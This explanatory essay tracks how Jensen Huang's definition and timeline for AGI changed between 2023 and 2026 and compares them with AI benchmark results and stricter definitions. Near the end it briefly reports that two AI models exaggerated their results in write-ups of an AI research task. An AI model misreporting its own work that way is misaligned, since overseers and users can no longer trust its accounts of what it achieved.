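Huang discussed AGI at least seven times after the DealBook interview, and he rarely used the same definition twice. In September 2026 he declared that AGI had arrived, more than two years before his five-year forecast ended. By then, however, he was using the term for something other than the software he had described to Sorkin.

### Two new targets in March 2024

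On 1 March 2024, at an economics summit at Stanford University, Huang made a much broader forecast than he had in November. He told the audience to list "every single test that you can possibly imagine" and guessed that AI would do well on all of them in five years, according to iTnews Asia's *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*. AI could already pass bar exams but struggled on specialised medical tests such as gastroenterology, and Huang expected it to pass those too. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, an account by SIEPR, the Stanford institute that held the summit, confirms that he meant every test a human takes.

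This standard was much harder to meet. A model that failed one specialist exam in a hundred could easily meet the test definition but would miss the Stanford target. Huang also dropped the comparison with a normal human, which was sensible because most people would fail a gastroenterology exam. The deadline moved by only three months, to March 2029.

He added that AGI might be much further off by other definitions, because scientists still disagreed about how human minds work and engineers need a defined goal. He was more forthcoming about reasoning than he had been with Sorkin. SIEPR reports that he expected future systems to think through problems over longer periods instead of answering at once.

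Later that month, at Nvidia's annual conference, he seems to have lowered the standard again. He said AGI would come within five years if it meant a set of tests on which software does very well, "or maybe 8% better than most people", according to VCPost's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Believes Human-Level AI Could Arrive in 5 Years* (2024), which took the quotation from TechCrunch. TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence* gives the same figure. But Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* says the software would have to do better than almost any human on tests in subjects such as maths, reading, logic and law. On a test where typical people score 50% and specialists 90%, a score of 54% is 8% better than typical, while beating almost everyone might take more than 90%. The direct quotation is better evidence than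 the paraphrase, so he probably meant something only slightly harder than the test definition.

### From forecast to announcement

By late 2025 Huang had stopped giving dates. At a *Financial Times* summit on 6 November, the journalist Madhumita Murgia asked a panel how many years it would take for machines to equal the intelligence of a human, or even of a clever animal like an octopus. Huang replied "we're already there" and then said that it didn't matter, according to a transcript on The Singju Post. He reasoned that AI had enough general intelligence to be useful to society. When Murgia checked that he meant now, he answered "Yeah" and added "You decide."

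In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI for Huang as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, a definition he admitted was perhaps ridiculous. He asked when that would be possible and suggested anything from five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

His explanation narrowed the claim considerably. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he imagines an AI agent building a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before the business folds. Huang pointed out that Fridman had said a billion, and "you didn't say forever". Two billion people paying 50 cents once would bring in $1 billion. But Fridman had asked about an AI that could win customers, manage a team and build up a company, and Huang argued only that a lucky app was "not out of the question". He didn't name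 an agent that had done even that, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) points out that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition. It is narrower than most, because building a business may not require the full range of human mental skills.

On 26 August an analyst, Ben Reitzes, asked Huang how AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's products, given that OpenAI expected to reach it by the end of the year. According to the transcript from NVIDIA (2026), Huang replied that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks". That is an odd qualification, because the G in AGI stands for general. He also called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He cared instead that AI did useful work at a profit, and that AI companies with more computing power would make more profit.

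Eleven days later, on 6 September, Huang congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) prints Huang's whole post, which gives the number of Nvidia chips used in training and the number coming next but doesn't define AGI.

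Some headlines in 2023 left out the condition in Huang's forecast. The later claim reported by Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* had no condition. The Times of Oman report used its own definition of AGI, AI that can match or surpass people at any intellectual task, and readers could easily have taken it for Huang's. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, pointed to his commercial interest in making the claim.

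Huang did offer a definition at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, the same month. According to 龙's *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, the host asked whether the AGI moment had come, and Huang thought it had. He said that he needs a self-driving car to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that such a car is already superintelligent within this narrow field, with a tenth of the accidents human drivers have.

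| Occasion | What Huang counted as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| DealBook, November 2023 | Software about as good as a normal human on many tests | By November 2028 |
| Stanford, March 2024 | AI that does well on every test | By March 2029 |
| Nvidia's conference, March 2024 | Software perhaps 8% better than most people on a set of tests | By March 2029 |
| *Financial Times* summit, November 2025 | Enough general intelligence to be useful | Already here |
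| Lex Fridman's podcast, March 2026 | AI that could build a $1 billion company, however briefly | Already here |
| Call with investors, August 2026 | AGI "for many tasks" | Already here |
| Post on X, September 2026 | No definition | Already here |
| All-In Summit, September 2026 | AI that beats people in a narrow field | Already here |

None of the later announcements used the test definition, so none of them can confirm the five-year remark. The All-In definition is nearly the opposite, since a car that can only drive is a highly specialised form of AI. Huang's forecast could still be right, even if he was careless in claiming credit for it. The fair way to check is to keep the 2023 definition and look at test results.

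### How AI did on the tests

Professional exams were the first tests that AI passed. In March 2023, eight months before the interview, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored about 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, where the passing score in New York is 266. OpenAI put that in the top tenth of candidates. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found this too generous, because the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it, and estimated that GPT-4 had beaten about 62% of first-time candidates. But nearly all of those candidates were law graduates, and a normal human who hasn't studied law would surely fail.

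Graduate-level science took a little longer. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search doesn't help much. Rein and colleagues released it in *GPQA* (2023), nine days before Huang's interview. GPT-4 got 39% of the questions right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% with web access, and people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset.

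Abstract puzzles are a better test of what Huang called basic intelligence, because they require almost no knowledge. Puzzles in the first two editions of ARC-AGI show a few coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, which the solver has to work out and apply. The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal as well as the rules.

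| Test | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 266 out of 400 to pass in New York | About 298 (GPT-4, 2023) |
| GPQA | 34% for non-specialists, 65% for specialists | 96.0% on the Diamond subset (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% for the average participant | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup (GPT-6 Astra) |

The last row gives two scores because the model was tested in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The other uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. The second setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and argues that a future AGI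 should be able to manage with the standard setup.

ARC Prize also measured how efficiently people learn the games. It tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who failed the level, so it reflects players somewhat better than typical. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

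These results satisfy the test definition if a "normal human" is a typical person. The date AI met it depends on which tests count. AI was ahead on professional exams before Huang spoke, and on the puzzle games by September 2026, two years before his deadline. The main gap in the evidence is GAIA, the set of simple but laborious questions on which people scored 92%. The AI score of 64.8% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is from 2025, and settling the matter would require a current score.

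The Stanford target is harder, and AI hasn't reached it. Specialists in many fields wrote the very difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam to stump AI. OpenAI reports that, even with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Hardly anyone could match those scores across all the subjects, but they don't amount to doing well on "every single test". Huang's deadline for that is still more than two years away.

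### When AI learned to reason

When Huang told Sorkin that AI couldn't reason yet, the models he was describing started writing their answers immediately. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During these steps, o1 could detect a mistake and try a different approach, much like the search for the best path that Huang had described on stage.

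OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. In December 2024, 13 months after the interview, OpenAI reported 96.7% for its next model, o3. By then, multi-step reasoning was no longer a fair example of something AI couldn't do, though AI arguably still did it unreliably over long tasks. In his post about Astra, Huang places o1 halfway between ChatGPT and AGI, which is a reasonable view of its importance.

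In 2026 AI began to produce chains of reasoning that no person had produced. For over a decade, the best result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186, OpenAI reports. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

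Without checking, a chain that long would almost certainly contain an error. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the model can try again. Most office work has no such checker, so a model can prove a famous theorem and still do badly on a long, ordinary project.

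AI also reasons well without a proof checker, at least on well-defined problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

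### What stricter definitions require

Many researchers who denied in 2026 that AGI existed knew that AI beat most people on exams, but they had other criteria. Kahn describes a Google DeepMind paper from that March, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. An AI would have to match the median adult in all ten. That adult needs only a secondary education, so the human in this definition is about as ordinary as Huang's. The hard part is matching that adult in every faculty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls current models "jagged", meaning far ahead of most people at some things and behind even average people at others, such as learning from experience or understanding social situations. Good tests didn't yet exist for half of the faculties, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for building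 some.

Kahn also covers a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas taken from a standard psychological model of human abilities. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. That figure is out of date because OpenAI has improved its models a great deal since then.

ARC Prize wouldn't call Astra AGI either, despite its 99.9% score. The organization defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. This is a fair objection to calling Astra AGI based on one test, though ARC Prize also has to keep designing harder tests to remain useful.

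At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI and gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, Fortune reported. His standard was a system with all the mental abilities people have, and he thought reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs, for instance in learning continuously. Yann LeCun, also at Davos, repeated that large language models would never reach human-level AGI. The proofs of 2026 make it harder to believe that such models are shallow, but they don't settle his objection about the physical world.

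OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the company left it out of the launch materials. Among the results OpenAI did publish, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, well ahead of its rivals but far from mastery. According to reporting that Kahn cites, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, and OpenAI lost money in 2025.

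Huang gave a good reason to distinguish an AI's performance on tests from its ability to do a job. He told Fridman that computer vision had been better than people at reading scans since about 2020, but the number of radiologists had grown. He argued that reading scans is one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease, and that faster reading lets a hospital see more patients.

Original research is harder still. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. A normal human couldn't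 have invented it either, so these results show that AI falls short of AGI only if AGI has to match experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a definition of that sort in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. They answered in April and May, before Astra and most of the year's results in mathematics, and might well give earlier dates now. But a single occupation that resists automation is enough to delay the milestone, however well AI does on exams.
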